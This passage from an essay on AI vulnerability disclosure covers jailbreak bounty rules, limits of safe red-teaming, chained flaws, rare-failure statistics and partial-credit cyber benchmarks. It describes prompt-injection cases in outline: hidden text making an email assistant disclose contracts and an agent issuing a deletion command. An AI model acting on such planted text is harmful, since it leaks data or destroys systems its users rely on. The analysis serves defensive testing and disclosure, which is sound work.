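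Anthropic's own rules weaken Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons. In the rules of its software bounty, published three months before their article, Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks and asks only for enough detail to repeat them. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it also encourages anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each company. Researchers can write to Anthropic's address without signing an NDA, though Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows that they may not get an answer.

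Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 comes close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, although it doesn't pay for submissions. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without an NDA, tell other vendors about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the model's recall, because biological jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous, are still subject to the stricter rules. Another possible reason for the difference is that publishing a biological jailbreak could do more damage. That would justify keeping the prompt and the answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say that a jailbreak existed and has been fixed.

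### Harms that nobody can safely test

Even a company that welcomes every report can't get proof of every weakness, because proving some of them would mean committing a crime or causing a disaster. Researchers can't build a biological weapon to test whether a model's instructions work, so they substitute harmless tasks, such as those in the laboratory trial with novices, and argue about how well the results apply to real weapons.

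The rules of safe testing can also exclude less extreme attacks that are entirely realistic. Anthropic's software bounty excludes phishing and other tricks on its staff, attacks that involve an insider, and attempts to overload its systems. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to show that it exists. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI requires researchers to use their own test accounts as the victims. These limits are sensible, since a company can't invite strangers to deceive its employees or read its customers' messages. But real attackers ignore them, and Mandiant found that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and organisational failures.

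The law and companies' terms of use also limit what researchers study. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. Their evidence comes from one proprietary model they had authorisation to use and from open-weight models whose licences allow such tests. Published research done this way will cover the models most people use less well than the models whose developers permit attacks.

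Gray Swan partly solves this problem by instructing testers to document a destructive action without performing it. A tester could show that an agent has permission to delete a company's backups and that hidden text can make it issue a deletion command in a copy of the system. The tester would then state in the report which step remains untested. Readers have to trust the tester's judgement about that step, but they can check everything before it.

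### Flaws that are dangerous only together

Two minor flaws can combine into one serious attack. Suppose an assistant reveals the names of files it is not allowed to open, and a separate flaw lets anyone who knows a file's exact name download it. The first flaw discloses almost nothing by itself, and the second is hard to use without names to try, but someone who uses both can download those files.

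Anthropic lets researchers combine several flaws in one report when they need to demonstrate impact. That helps a researcher who has found all the flaws an attack requires. If two researchers have each found one, both reports may look trivial, and an NDA can stop the two from sharing their findings. Only the company can then connect the reports, and it will not do so if it discarded the first before the second arrived.

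Testing every combination is expensive. Among *n* minor flaws, the number of possible pairs is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

Forty flaws make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most combinations are useless, but a team can narrow the search by recording what each flaw requires and what it provides. In the example, the download flaw requires a file name and the other flaw provides one, so a simple search of the records would match them.

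### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A test may also be too small to catch a rare failure. Suppose an assistant gives a user dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations, independently each time. The chance of seeing this at least once in a test of 10,000 conversations is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

About nine out of ten such tests would find nothing. A million real conversations would produce about ten failures, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99.99 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure in testing, the team would need to run about 300,000 conversations.

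By the rule of three, finding no failures in 10,000 test conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million uses. A team that accurately reports finding no failures therefore can't conclude that users will see none. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. If the failure occurs only in a language or situation that the test leaves out, a much larger test will miss it too.

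A team that sees a rare failure may be unable to repeat it. If an unusual message caused the failure, sending the same message again should reproduce it, giving the team a reliable proof of concept. If the cause was an unlucky random choice of words by the model, the team could repeat the conversation thousands of times without success. Testers should therefore save the complete conversation and the model's settings whenever something unexpected happens, because the two causes are hard to tell apart later from a summary.

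### Recording findings before ranking them

The easiest remedy is to decide separately whether to record a finding and whether to act on it. For an unproven finding, the tester could record what they saw, which step is missing, what would make the weakness dangerous, and when someone should look again. The finding would stay out of the order of repairs until one of those facts changed. For the email assistant that only drafts replies, the tester would record that hidden text can make the model disclose contracts and that the firm should review this before switching on automatic replies.

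Such a list takes staff time to maintain and would be valuable to an intruder. It also creates legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's written record of its models' dangers could later help someone sue it for negligence. A company that fears this may prefer not to acknowledge reports at all.

An outside organisation could hold the records instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one that would check who is submitting, grade every report by the same criteria, and notify all affected developers at once. It would allow a limited time for repairs before publication and pay researchers from a fund to which the developers contribute. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into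 CERT/CC's process. A central body could recognise when two developers had each received a report of half of the same attack. But it would be a single target for theft, and it could achieve little if developers ignored it.

Setting aside time for exploration helps testers find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in the instructions. Feffer and colleagues note that Gray Swan's professionals received $2,000 for ten hours, so reserving a fifth of the time would cost $400 per tester. The team would also lose whatever testers would otherwise have found in those two hours. It can judge whether the reserved time is too large by counting how many exploratory findings someone later confirms. It should allow a year or more for this, because some findings will matter only after the product changes.

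### Credit for partial progress

Testers can also give partial credit when only some steps of an attack work. In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan describes a four-level scale: finding a flaw, triggering it, using it to run unauthorised code, and achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. A model that finds the flaw but can't exploit it gets more credit than one that finds nothing.

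This is fairly simple when the testers already know the flaw, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* attempts it when they don't. The benchmark measures how well AI models can attack real phones, databases, online services and networks that have their normal defences in place. Irregular gives each model a goal and a starting point, but plants no flaws and offers no hints about where to look. The model succeeds by obtaining a hidden piece of text that should be accessible only to someone who has reached the goal.

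Irregular places markers to detect partial success. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, which points to a previously unknown flaw even if the model never reaches its goal. Experts review the attempts that need interpretation, helped by a scoring program that Irregular has calibrated against their grades.

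In one phone test, a model combined several flaws to reach private information. A test of single flaws would miss this kind of attack. Irregular reports that other models found real flaws without completing an attack, and that it is disclosing the new flaws to the vendors. It has not yet published success rates or said how often its experts agreed on partial credit, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the grades are.

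The method is expensive. Irregular spent six months building the benchmark, which needs racks of physical devices that it can reset after each attempt. The results also go out of date as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that a model tested in June can't be compared with one tested in September, even on the same version of the benchmark, because the tasks may have become easier. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so these developers could presumably afford such tests. A small company could use Yan's four levels for much less money.

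Partial credit can also exaggerate a danger. Irregular itself warns that a flaw may be in code that the deployed product never runs, or that an attacker's input never reaches. A marker shows that the model got somewhere it shouldn't have, but someone still has to work out whether the next step is possible. Partial credit is a good reason to investigate a finding further, but not to prioritize it over a flaw that attackers already use.

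### The burden of unproven reports

The strongest argument for demanding proof is that it saves time for the people who read the reports. Writing a plausible description of a flaw used to take some skill. A language model can now do it in seconds, while checking it may still take an engineer an hour. Anthropic's 2026 rules address this by letting the company close false or theoretical reports that came from an automated scanner or an AI model, and by requiring every researcher to validate a flaw before submitting it. Volunteers who maintain free software have far less time to spare than a large AI developer, but the rules suggest that such reports are a nuisance even for Anthropic, which doesn't publish how many it receives.

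Requiring a proof of concept filters reports less well than it did, because models can write proofs of concept too, and VulnCheck found that some of these are useless. The requirement works best if the company can automatically run each proof on a test system and check whether it does what the report claims.

In an invented example, a company's bounty programme receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 describe real flaws, and each report takes an hour to check. The company then decides to read only reports with a working proof of concept. This leaves 100 false reports and 40 real ones, so the staff save 860 hours a month and miss ten real flaws, or 86 hours saved for each flaw missed. That trade is good if the missed flaws are minor, but terrible if any of them would let an attacker take every customer's data.

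The standard of proof should therefore depend on the possible harm. A company could require a working demonstration for a flaw that exposes one user's settings, but accept a well-argued report alone for a flaw that might help someone make a biological weapon. It could also accept unproven reports only from researchers whose earlier findings were sound, or require every unproven report to include a test that would confirm or rule out the flaw. Both rules would reduce the number of reports to review, but the first would make it harder for newcomers to have their reports considered.

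Whatever rule it chooses, the company can measure what the rule discards. In the example, it could pick 100 of the 860 closed reports at random each month and check them properly. This would take 100 of the hours it saved and have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten missed flaws. After a few months, the company would have a fair estimate of how many real flaws it was missing by demanding proof, and how serious they were.
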